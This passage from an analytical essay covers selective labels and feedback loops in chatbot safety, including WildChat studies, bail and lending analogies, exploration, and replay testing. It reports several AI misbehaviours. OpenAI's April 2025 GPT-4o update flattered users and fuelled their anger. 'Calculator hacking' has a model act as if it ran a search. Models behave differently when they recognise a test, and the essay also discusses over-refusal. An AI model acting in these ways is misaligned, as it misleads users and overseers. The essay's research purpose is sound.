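The researchers also used WildChat to look for the process in real use. They started with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users and removed 97,809 whose openings matched many others, since these probably came from software. A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with broad groups near the root and specific concepts at the tips. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

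If the tree contains *T* concepts, and *s* is the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages, the diversity score is

1 − log E[*T*/*s*] / log *T*.

The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. With a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000, but only 0.33 if 99% of pairs were unrelated and 1% were identical. The score therefore depends heavily on exact repetition, and a few people sending repetitive messages could lower it.

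Qiu and colleagues tested the prediction that diversity falls over time and found mixed evidence. On the main measure, it fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. They also predicted that the trend would bend downwards when the website replaced one version of a model with a newer one. To test this, they compared the slopes of curves fitted separately before and after each switch, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. The trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test (p < 0.05 each). Five other versions of the measure gave broadly similar results for two of the switches, but for the third, to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the downward bend was clear on only two of the six measures.

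A change in who uses the website could produce the same bend. If a new version attracted people with narrower interests, the average would fall even if no individual user had changed. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for each person's identity, language, stage of use and other factors. After updates, diversity within these users' conversations was lower on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, and p was 0.07 on the main measure. This makes a change in users less likely to explain the whole effect among very active people, but the check didn't cover the other 99%.

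Repetitive automated use may also explain part of the effect. The results became stronger when the researchers put the suspected software conversations back in, so the filter may have missed some that contributed to the remaining effect. News events, school terms and changes to the website could also have coincided with a switch. With only three dates, coincidence is hard to rule out, particularly if the two versions from January 2024 went live close together.

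Even if the updates did cause the falls, this would show only that models affect what users ask, which is half of the proposed loop. A new model can change what people ask by behaving differently, whether or not its developer trained it on users' earlier conversations. OpenAI probably did not train the later versions on WildChat's own messages, because the WildChat website used OpenAI's API, and OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023. Qiu and colleagues reply that WildChat's users only need to resemble ChatGPT's users in general. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the link from users' messages to the next model indirect.

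The two WildChat studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Zhu and colleagues found more variety in the wording of people who had chosen a different model, while Qiu and colleagues found less variety in the subjects that all users raised after the website updated the model behind an existing option. A person could easily try new wordings for a narrower set of subjects.

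### Ratings and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

A user's rating can affect a model more directly than a change in wording. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

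OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with changes involving user memory and more recent data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

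OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the reactions of a small number of users who had tried the update and seemed to like it.

That trial was a weak check on this fault, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were among the results it measured. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts their ratings will record an improvement. The experts' opinion was more useful because it did not depend on whether users felt pleased. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes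 over time.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its trials, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. These measures are the right kind of correction because they add judgements that don't come from ordinary ratings. OpenAI's account includes no figures on how well they work.

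The episode is consistent with the controlled experiments in which training on users' approval made models too willing to agree with them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also withdrew the update before training a successor on people's reactions to it, so we can't tell whether another round of training would have made the problem worse.

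Some users prefer a warmer assistant. Zhu and colleagues recall that users complained when OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, including some who felt they had lost a companion. Ratings from such users are sincere, and collecting more of them would not have removed the problem.

### After a refusal

A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, give the reply a low rating, or leave. Public logs contain little evidence of how often each happens. Refusals were rare in the LMSYS and WildChat samples described at the start. Neither of the later WildChat studies compares what people did after a refusal with what they did after an answer, and WildChat contains no ratings.

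The companies' data rules affect which of these reactions a developer can learn from. If the nurse rephrases her question in the same conversation, one record contains both the refusal and the successful attempt. If she opens a new conversation, they are in separate records that someone has to connect. This may be impossible at Anthropic if she rated the refusal, because the company removes the user's identity from rated conversations and doesn't combine them with her other conversations. At OpenAI, if she had opted out of training, a thumbs-down would still make the conversation available for it, but leaving without a rating would not.

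Complaints are a poor measure of over-refusal. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses 100 people, and 10 rate the response down, 40 rephrase and 50 leave. If users later decide that rating is pointless and only 5 of the next 100 do it, complaints will halve even though the assistant has not improved.

Departures are hard to identify even in a complete log. WildChat distinguishes users by an anonymised internet address, so someone whose address changes looks like one user leaving and another arriving. Those who stay are also a selected group. Zhu and colleagues found that people whose first few conversations varied more in wording kept using the site for longer. Each increase of 0.01 in their measure of variety was associated with about 5 to 6% more days of use. Trying different wordings may have helped people get more from the assistant, or people with more uses for it may have needed more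 wordings. In either case, a log of experienced users under-represents those who tried one approach and gave up, who could include many people the assistant refused early on.

In the earlier example, 150 users stopped sending requests containing "poison" after the assistant began refusing them. These users may have reworded their questions, given up, moved to temporary chats or business accounts, or switched to a competitor. Other people may never have tried because a colleague told them it would not work. To narrow down the explanations, a company could check whether the same accounts are still active and whether questions about a "maximum safe dose" have increased. It would have to survey people who left or never asked, and those who answered would again be a selected group.

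## Field evidence from decisions that varied by chance or were randomised

A lender can learn how rejected applicants might have behaved from similar people whom another lender accepted, or by deliberately accepting a few applicants it would normally refuse. Both approaches provide labels that the lender's usual rule would have hidden.

Without such labels, developers have to make assumptions about the missing ones. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five ways of handling missing labels in bail data and found that switching between them changed the predictions more than switching between types of model did. The leading offence and the type of attorney were among the three most important features every time, so a developer who checked only which features the model relied on could easily have missed the changes in its predictions.

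### Lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign defendants to judges almost at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of people, but some release far more of them than others. The lenient judges' records contain outcomes for the kind of defendant that a strict judge would have jailed.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in leniency between human decision-makers to compare them with an algorithm, a method it calls *contraction*. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A stricter judge with 100 similar defendants releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. To match the stricter judge's release rate, the algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and hypothetically jails the 20 riskiest. Because those 20 were actually released, the court knows whether they returned. If 10 of them did not, the algorithm's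 remaining 70 include 8 who failed to return, compared with the stricter judge's 12.

This comparison has no missing labels, but it tests the lenient judge and the algorithm as a combined rule, because the algorithm can't release the 10 people the judge has already jailed. Contraction also can't assess any rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. If that judge handled few cases, the estimate will be imprecise, so a court with one very lenient judge may have less evidence than it seems to.

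Kleinberg and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. In one simulation, their algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mostly means failing to return to court, because state law required New York judges to consider only that risk. The simulation lets the algorithm release people whom judges had jailed, so its results depend on estimates of how those people would have behaved. The near-random assignment of judges provides a check on those estimates, except for defendants whom every judge would jail.

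Judges may also care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as violence or racial inequity, so a decision that looks like a mistake may be deliberate. Ashesh Rambachan tried to separate mistakes from preferences, and estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a much narrower claim than saying that an algorithm should replace them.

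A randomised trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues gave a less favourable result for algorithms. They decided at random whether a judge would see an algorithm's risk assessment. Seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate. The trial used a different algorithm and a different court, so it doesn't refute the New York result, but it is a reason not to generalise from that result.

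### What different decision-makers can reveal

Statisticians call the assignment of judges an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that shifts a decision without otherwise being connected to the outcome. Chen and colleagues set out three conditions for using it with selective labels:

- *Relevance*: among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of decision-maker affects the decision.
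- *Independence*: among such cases, the assignment is unrelated to the true label and to any unrecorded factors.
- *Exclusion*: the decision-maker affects the recorded label only by deciding whether anyone observes it.

These conditions narrow the range for the true rate but usually don't determine it exactly. Each judge's decisions give one range. Suppose Judge A releases 80 of 100 defendants and 5 of them fail to return. If Judge A had released everyone, between 5 and 25 would have failed to return, depending on the 20 people in jail. Judge B releases 60 of 100 similar defendants and 12 fail to return, which gives a range from 12 to 52. Since both ranges must contain the true figure, it lies between 12 and 25.

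The second judge helps here only because the two disagree about whom to release. If A released everyone B would, plus others, A's range would always lie inside B's. Adding ten strict judges to one lenient judge would then enlarge the sample but not narrow the bounds.

Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the exact rate. With two judges, it divides the difference in their numbers of failures by the difference in their numbers of releases. If A releases 80 of 100 people and 12 fail, while B releases 50 of 100 and 6 fail, the estimate is 6/30, or 20%. When A releases everyone B would, this is the failure rate among the 30 additional people. The formula applies that rate to all 100, including the 20 whom even A jailed.

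That step needs a further assumption about unrecorded factors. It holds, for example, if the recorded features contain everything useful for predicting the outcome, if the unrecorded factors that influence judges are independent of those that influence defendants, or if the unrecorded factors change the chance of release by the same amount for every judge. In the earlier pair, where the judges disagreed about whom to release, the formula gives (5 − 12)/(80 − 60), or −35%. A failure rate can't be negative, so with large samples this result would prove the assumption wrong, but a wrong assumption usually doesn't produce an impossible rate.

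Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 real home loans with known outcomes, simulating ten loan officers and hiding the labels of applicants those officers rejected. Inverse-propensity weighting on recorded features did about as well as making no correction, because the simulated officers also used information that the dataset lacked. The method based on ranges gave more accurate classifiers than the exact formula, even when the formula's extra assumption held. They suggest this is because the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate. Because the officers were simulated, the test can't show how well real officers meet the conditions.

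Another option is to extrapolate. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) imagine a judge who releases almost everyone. If cases were randomly assigned to judges, the misconduct rate among the people this judge released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but that rate may be possible to estimate from the trend among real judges. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 12%, 15% and 18% among those released, extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 21% at full release.

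This approach does not require all judges to rank defendants in the same order, which is an advantage over many earlier studies. However, it assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. Without that assumption, data from the judge who releases 90% of defendants only narrow the overall rate to between 16.2% and 26.2%.

### Could moderators or model versions serve the same purpose?

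Chat companies often run two versions of an assistant at once and assign users to them at random. This resembles a court with two judges, and it satisfies independence at the start of the experiment. Exclusion is harder to satisfy because a new version may write different answers as well as refuse less, whereas a judge who decides whether a defendant goes free doesn't change who the defendant is. A harmless answer from one version is therefore weak evidence of what the other would have written.

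A better design would keep the assistant fixed and vary only the guard model's blocking threshold. For each request, the company could choose at random whether to block scores above 0.8 or only those above 0.9. Every request scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 would then have some chance of being answered by the same assistant. Requests scoring above 0.9 would still always be blocked, so comparing the two settings couldn't show how the assistant would have answered them.

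Randomising by user instead of by request would bring back performative feedback. People assigned to the stricter guard would learn to reword their questions, and after a few weeks the two groups would be sending different requests. Comparing one release with the next gives even weaker evidence, because users, news and the assistant all change between releases.

Human moderators are more like judges if the company assigns them cases at random. When a lenient moderator leaves up a post that a stricter colleague would have removed, later complaints may reveal harm that removal would have hidden. But many companies have reason to send difficult cases to senior staff, which would make the choice of moderator depend on the case. If a detailed rulebook requires every moderator to remove a certain kind of post, there is no variation to study, just as there is none when every version of an assistant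 refuses a certain kind of request.

### Tasting apples that look bad

If decisions don't already vary by chance, someone can randomise them. The simplest model of this is *apple tasting*, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied in a paper of that name (2000). Apples arrive one at a time, and a learner decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it. The learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so it never finds out about the good apples it throws away.

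Suppose a learner that saw every answer would make at most *M* mistakes before it had learned the rule. Now it sees an answer only when it tastes, and it tastes apples that look bad with probability *p*. Over *T* apples, this costs at most *pT* unnecessary tastings. A wrongly discarded apple corrects the learner only if it happens to be tasted, so each correction takes 1/*p* such mistakes on average. The expected total is at most about

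*pT* + *M*/*p*,

which is smallest when *p* = √(*M*/*T*). With *M* = 10 and 100,000 apples, the learner should taste 1% of those that look bad. It can then expect at most about 2,000 mistakes, while a learner that never tasted them could go on making the same mistake indefinitely.

For an assistant, a harmful answer may be much worse than a wrongful refusal. If it is *w* times as bad, the best probability becomes √(*M*/(*wT*)). With *w* = 100, the probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, which limits exploration to about 100 answers, but the bound then allows up to 10,000 wrongful refusals. The best amount of exploration therefore depends on *w*. The model also assumes that apples with the same appearance are always equally good, whereas two people can send the same question with different intentions.

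Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, allow for that kind of uncertainty. Their lender gains 1 − *c* when a borrower repays and loses *c* when one defaults, so it should accept anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds *c*. In an example based on American credit scores, the lender needs 70% of its loans repaid to break even. It starts by accepting only scores above some cut-off, collects data on 10,000 applicants' scores, and fits a model to set a new rule. Initial cut-offs of 650 or more led to practically useless rules, while more lenient ones could lead to nearly optimal rules.

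They prove that repeated retraining almost certainly fails if the first rule is too strict and no update ever accepts a kind of applicant that the previous rule rejected. This can happen with methods that change only in response to errors in their training data, because a very cautious lender whose borrowers all repay has no errors to learn from. Other methods can avoid this by extrapolating, as the more lenient lenders in the example did, but the lender is then relying on predictions about kinds of applicants for which it has no data.

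Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, even if it is small. A lender can accept everyone it expects to repay and a small random share of the others, then weight the results to account for the different chances of acceptance. As that share shrinks towards zero, the lender's expected profit approaches the best possible. A fixed schedule, such as accepting every *n*th applicant, could also work, though they note that applicants might discover and exploit it.

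If the lender records each applicant's features and chance of acceptance, exploration also ensures that labels are missing at random. Liu and colleagues show that one can then determine exactly which trade-offs between accuracy and fairness are achievable, rather than only a range, as long as no applicant's chance of acceptance is too close to zero.

### When another label is worth its cost

The method of Kilbertus and colleagues does not count the lender's losses during learning. A presentation by IBM Research (2021) lists this as a drawback. Wei's acceptance policy, described earlier, includes these losses, and a small calculation shows why it starts out lenient.

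Suppose a lender breaks even when 60% of a group repays, and each later reward counts for 90% of the one before. It knows almost nothing about the group, and its initial belief is worth one repayment and one default. The estimated chance of repayment is 50%, so accepting the next applicant costs 0.1 on average. If that applicant repays, the estimate rises to 67%, and accepting everyone from then on is worth (0.67 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.67. If the applicant defaults, the lender can stop. Accepting is therefore worth at least

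−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.2.

Now suppose the estimate of 50% comes from 50 repayments in 100 loans. The true rate is unlikely to be above 60%, and even learning it exactly would be worth only about 0.004, so the lender should stop. Only one of the two groups is worth exploring, even though their estimated rates are the same. A company that explores should therefore consider how many labels support each refusal as well as how risky the requests look.

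Many lenders would prefer to explore only just below their cut-off, where mistakes cost least and a small change in the estimate could change the decision. A guard model that blocks scores above 0.8 could likewise let through some requests between 0.8 and 0.9. This works well if risk rises steadily with the score, since a high rate of harm just above the cut-off then implies a higher rate further up. But it misses harmless requests that the guard scores very high. For example, a nurse's question about paracetamol might score 0.97 because of one word, and would still always be blocked.

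### Loans, payments, tax returns and cargo

Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2010) describes a field experiment with applicants whom a South African lender had rejected but who had come close to qualifying. The researchers randomly selected some of them for a second chance at a loan with an annual interest rate of about 200%. Borrowers benefited on a wide range of measures, and there was some evidence that the loans were profitable, so the old cut-off had apparently excluded people worth lending to.

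Loan officers made the final decisions and did not approve everyone the researchers selected, so comparing people who received loans with those who did not would have reintroduced selection bias. The random offer can still serve as an instrumental variable because it changed who got a loan. But the experiment provides no evidence about applicants far below the cut-off.

Some lenders lend to a random sample of all applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues used such a sample to test methods of reject inference. It gave them a test set that no scoring model had selected, which ordinary loan records can't provide. The lender pays for this through defaults. If it needs 70% of loans repaid to break even and a random sample repays at 40%, it loses on average 0.3 times the amount at stake per loan, or 300 times that amount over a thousand loans.

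Fraud filters create the same gap, because a company that blocks a payment can't see whether the cardholder would later have disputed it. The payments company Stripe addressed this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, with a lower probability for those with higher fraud scores. Stripe's Michael Manapat described the method in a talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Letting through fewer high-scoring payments reduces the losses from obvious fraud, but inverse-propensity weighting then gives each of them a larger weight, so one unexpected outcome among them can dominate the estimate.

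Tax authorities have audited people at random for decades. The American Internal Revenue Service's National Research Program draws returns at random from different groups of taxpayers. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits. An earlier programme last surveyed returns for 1988, and the agency dropped the next survey in the 1990s after objections to its cost and the burden on taxpayers. For years afterwards, the formula had to rely on data from the 1988 returns.

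An audit result is also an imperfect label. Examiners miss some unreported income, particularly when no employer or bank has reported it, so the agency adjusts its estimates upwards. Random selection prevents bias in who gets labelled, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. Reviewers of chat conversations can likewise miss harmful requests that are well disguised.

In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2022) replayed several years of import records from three African countries to compare ways of choosing which goods to inspect. Inspecting only the most suspicious goods brought in more revenue at first. Inspecting a mixture of suspicious goods and goods the model was unsure about eventually did better, because trade patterns changed and the model needed new examples. The uncertain goods were not a random sample, so they were more useful for improving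 the model than for measuring how much fraud it missed.

### Reading conversations that nobody flagged

The easiest way for a chat company to explore is to review some unflagged conversations. This releases no new answers, since the assistant has already replied. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 60 harmful conversations and misses 40. A random sample of 1,000 of the 9,850 unflagged conversations would contain about four of those 40. The estimated recall would then be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 37% to 85%. This interval rules out the 100% recall that the company's own records imply, but it is too wide to show whether a new monitor with 70% recall is an improvement.

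The precision of the estimate depends more on how many harmful conversations reviewers find than on how many they read. When harm is rare, the relative error in the estimated number missed is about one divided by the square root of the number found. Four finds give an error of about 50%. An error of 10% would take a hundred finds, which at this rate means reading about 25,000 conversations. A large service has that many, but reading them costs money and intrudes on the privacy of users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

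Sampling more heavily from cases rated riskier can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of the unflagged conversations contains 30 of the 40 harmful ones. Taking half of the 1,000 reviews from that tenth and half from the rest lowers the typical error in the estimate from about 19 missed conversations to about 14. Taking all of them from the top tenth would find more harmful conversations, but it would leave no chance of review for the other 90%, which contains the monitor's least expected mistakes.

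Such a sample also gives the next monitor correctly labelled examples of what the old one missed, but four are too few to learn much from. Repeating the review each month would add more, although the older examples may become less relevant if users learn to avoid detection.

### Answering some refused requests

For refusals, exploration means releasing answers that the assistant would normally withhold. In the earlier illustration, one unlucky batch of 20 labels makes the assistant permanently refuse a type of request it should answer, so it would eventually refuse every type.

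Now suppose it answers 10% of the requests of each refused type. With 20 requests a round, it gets two labels a round and needs ten rounds to collect a new batch of 20. There is then a 95.7% chance that the batch looks normal and the assistant starts answering that type again. On average, a type spends about 23 rounds answered and 10.5 refused, so the share of types wrongly refused settles near

10.5/(23.1 + 10.5) ≈ 31%.

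The table gives the same calculation for other rates, and the resulting harm for a type that really is dangerous, with 40% of answers harmful.

| Share of refused requests answered | Rounds to collect 20 labels | Types wrongly refused in the long run | Harmful answers per round from a dangerous type |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | Never | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 82% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 10 | 31% | 0.8 |
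| 50% | 2 | 8% | 4 |

Exploration at 1% helps little because mistakes still arise much faster than the new labels can correct them. Pooling old and new labels, as described earlier, would leave far fewer mistakes to correct through exploration.

Estimates from exploration have sampling error too, so a company that explores too little can end up with harmful answers and no usable estimate. If the assistant answers 20 of the 200 "poison" requests at random, about four answers will be harmful, and the estimated rate of harm will be about 20%, with a standard error of nine percentage points. That is too imprecise to show whether the true rate is below a limit of 25%. Answering 80 requests would halve the error but produce about 16 harmful answers.

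Users may also respond to the exploration. If a request that the system would normally refuse has an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. Fraudsters could do the same with a payment filter. The company could make one random choice for each user and type of request and keep to it, so that repeating the request doesn't help. Users could still open new accounts or reword the request until the system treats it as a different type.

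### May a company answer harmful requests to get data?

An obvious objection is that the company would be answering these requests to improve its statistics, even though it suspects that some are harmful and the people who might be hurt have not agreed to take part. Kilbertus and colleagues call it unethical to release defendants by coin flip, and say that criminal justice needs a wider discussion about decisions that involve chance. Studies of lenient judges avoid this problem because the judges had already made their decisions, so the researchers added no risk.

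The objection is right for the most dangerous requests. If one answer could help someone make a biological weapon, no reduction in over-refusal would justify releasing it at random. The apple-tasting formula gives the same result, since *p* approaches zero as *w* grows. The company then has to accept that it will not learn from its logs how often such refusals were mistaken.

Most refusals are not like that, and a refusal can also do harm that no one records, as when a nurse needs to know a toxic dose for her work. A fixed cut-off is also less principled than it looks, because a request scoring 0.81 may differ from one scoring 0.79 only in incidental wording. Some of the labels can come from safer sources, though each source is incomplete.

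The safest method is to review answers without releasing them. The company generates an answer privately, and a qualified person checks whether it is accurate and whether it contains dangerous instructions. A pharmacist could clear the nurse's answer this way. But because nobody receives the answer, the company can't learn whether it would have helped her or what someone else sending the same request would have done with it.

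The company could answer some requests it would normally refuse, but only where the worst plausible result is mild, such as an offensive joke or poor advice about a minor matter. Someone could check each answer before users see it. This would provide real reactions and show which refusals are unnecessary. However, a person or model must assess severity in advance. If the guard that caused the over-refusal also makes this assessment, it may exclude the same requests it wrongly blocks.

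Tests with trusted users can go further into sensitive subjects. A hospital could let verified pharmacists and nurses use an assistant with looser rules and report whether the answers were useful. This would be good evidence of what health workers lose when the assistant refuses to answer them, and they could agree to take part, but it would be poor evidence about everyone else. If a fifth of anonymous people who ask about poison would misuse the answer and none of the verified staff would, the trial would show no misuse, however many staff took part. The company could use that result to justify answering verified staff, but it would need evidence about anonymous users to justify answering them.

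## Tests of counterfactual and inferred labels

Exploration obtains missing labels by giving some users an answer they would not otherwise have received. A developer can also look for a *counterfactual label*, the label a case would have had under a different decision, without changing what any user sees. The developer can write the withheld answer in private and grade it, infer the label from experts' decisions, or estimate it statistically.

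### Writing the withheld answer

Suppose the assistant has refused all 200 "poison" requests. The developer has a model write the answers privately, and qualified reviewers judge 40 of them harmful. Because *Y* is a reviewer's verdict, these reviews supply every missing label and give the true overall rate of 5.6%. This method doesn't require overlap or labels to be missing at random, but it doesn't measure how the answers would affect users.

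A safety-trained model may refuse a harmful query again when asked in private. *BingoGuard* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to answer harmful queries so that their answers could help train a guard model. The project did not release those fine-tuned models. Using them to write all the harmful examples could teach the guard to recognise which model wrote a response instead of judging its content, a risk similar to the refusal shortcut described earlier.

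Pharmacists can read 200 answers but not millions, so developers often use a model as the grader. Suppose a guard flags 70% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones in ordinary traffic. If it flags a share *s* of the new answers, the corrected rate of harm is

(*s* − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05).

For the 200 "poison" answers, the guard should flag 28 harmful and 8 harmless ones, or 18%, and the formula gives the right rate of 20%. But a guard trained on logs without answers to such requests may flag only 40% of the harmful ones. It would then flag 24 answers in total, and the formula would give 10.8%, about half the true rate. Checking the guard on ordinary traffic would not reveal the mistake, so someone has to review a sample of the newly written answers.

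### Replaying conversations through a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested private generation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. They used GPT-5 Thinking to grade these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and later to measure how often the new model misbehaved in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, although the researchers made some of the predictions in retrospect.

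They compared replay with an older OpenAI test made of prompts on which earlier models had failed. Where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the older test in 7. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it had found no failures in any model and so could not predict a direction. The comparison is small, but it supports the earlier argument that a test built from one model's failures poorly predicts how another model will do overall.

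Replay also predicted the size of most rates fairly well. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better on average than assuming that every rate was unchanged from the previous model. It did better mainly where the rate had changed substantially.

Replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the replay software on older conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and on conversations from its own. They traced most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service.

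That check also gives a rare measurement of the effect of changing traffic. Switching between the two sets of conversations changed the predicted rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. This figure combines any performative feedback from the switch of models with the effects of news, seasons and the earlier replies already in each conversation. The two models belong to the same series, and the researchers warn against expecting similar results when a model gains major new abilities.

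A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which gives real conversations another advantage over invented tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones.

If the assistant is an agent, the withheld output may be an action, such as deleting a file, that nobody should carry out just to get a label. For coding agents, the researchers had a model simulate the result of each action, using the original transcript, a copy of the code and records of past results. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without those aids, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

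Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Sample size limits which faults researchers can find. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for faults that are rarer but severe.

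Replay is limited by the selection in the logs it starts from. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to train on them, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. They also generated only one new reply per conversation. If a user left after a refusal, replay can produce a new answer to her last message but not the questions she would have asked next. Replay also can't cover messages that users never sent because they expected a refusal.

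The study tracked disallowed content and misaligned actions, not wrongful refusals. A developer could adapt it by sampling refused requests, generating answers without the refusal rule, and having experts grade those answers.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

The same graders scored the replies before and after release, so a close match between the two rates doesn't prove that either is correct. If a model gives 50 harmful replies per 100,000 and the grader detects only 30 of them in both replay and real use, the prediction will look perfect but both rates will be too low. OpenAI had validated its graders separately, which is the right remedy if the validation includes the kinds of reply that earlier models withheld.

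Several models may share the same mistake, so a second grader helps only if its errors differ. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested combining a classifier that reads the conversation with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. But the probe was trained on another classifier's labels, so it could still copy mistakes in those labels.

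*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes using a language model to estimate how much content on a platform breaks the rules, with people checking samples of its work. The platform keeps this model separate from its enforcement models and never uses the model's labels to act against users, so users have no reason to adapt to it. Its mistakes also can't affect which content is removed, as an enforcement model's can.

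*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) estimates whether a safety classifier's verdict follows the developer's written policy, and uses those estimates to detect when traffic has changed. The estimates could direct reviewers to doubtful verdicts, but they don't replace the reviewers' judgements.

### Running a classifier without letting it block

In a *shadow deployment*, a new guard scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked, while users still receive their answers. Reviewers then have the real answer and the user's reaction for every case the guard would have stopped. Neither is available once the guard starts blocking, so the shadow period is the best time to measure its precision. Any older guard that is still running still hides the answers it blocks.

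Anthropic ran the system from *Constitutional Classifiers++* this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic during December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the original system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had tested on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. The older figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals. It is also a rate per conversation rather than per query, and a conversation may contain several queries, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change of unit.

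More importantly, these are flag rates, and a guard that picked queries at random could also have a rate of 0.05%. To measure a guard's precision and recall, reviewers would still have to read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example of a shadow period exposing a faulty rule. The rule, part of an error detector for an AI agent, flagged repeated stock phrases because they suggest invented content. On its first day, it raised false alarms about a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The alarms would have recurred daily, but the detector was not yet enforcing anything, so the developers could correct the rule before it did damage. The corrected rule then ran for 26 days without an alarm. If the days were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of days with a false alarm is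 about 11%. The alarm-free run does not show how many real faults the detector would catch.

Shadow results come from users who haven't yet reacted to the new guard. In the earlier example, 150 of the 160 honest users stop sending "poison" requests once the assistant refuses all such requests. A guard that blocks these requests would therefore have a precision of 20% in the shadow period and 80% afterwards, even though the guard itself had not improved.

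### Borrowing labels from experts who agree

When nobody can obtain the withheld outcome, experts' decisions may substitute for it. If doctors never order a certain test for healthy young patients, there will be no results to learn from, but their agreement may be good evidence that the test is unnecessary.

De-Arteaga and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in their 2018 paper. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. When the model predicts that a case had only a small chance of getting the decision that reveals its label (below 5% in their experiments), they add the case to the training data with the expert's decision as its label. They can then use inverse-propensity weights to correct for the remaining selection.

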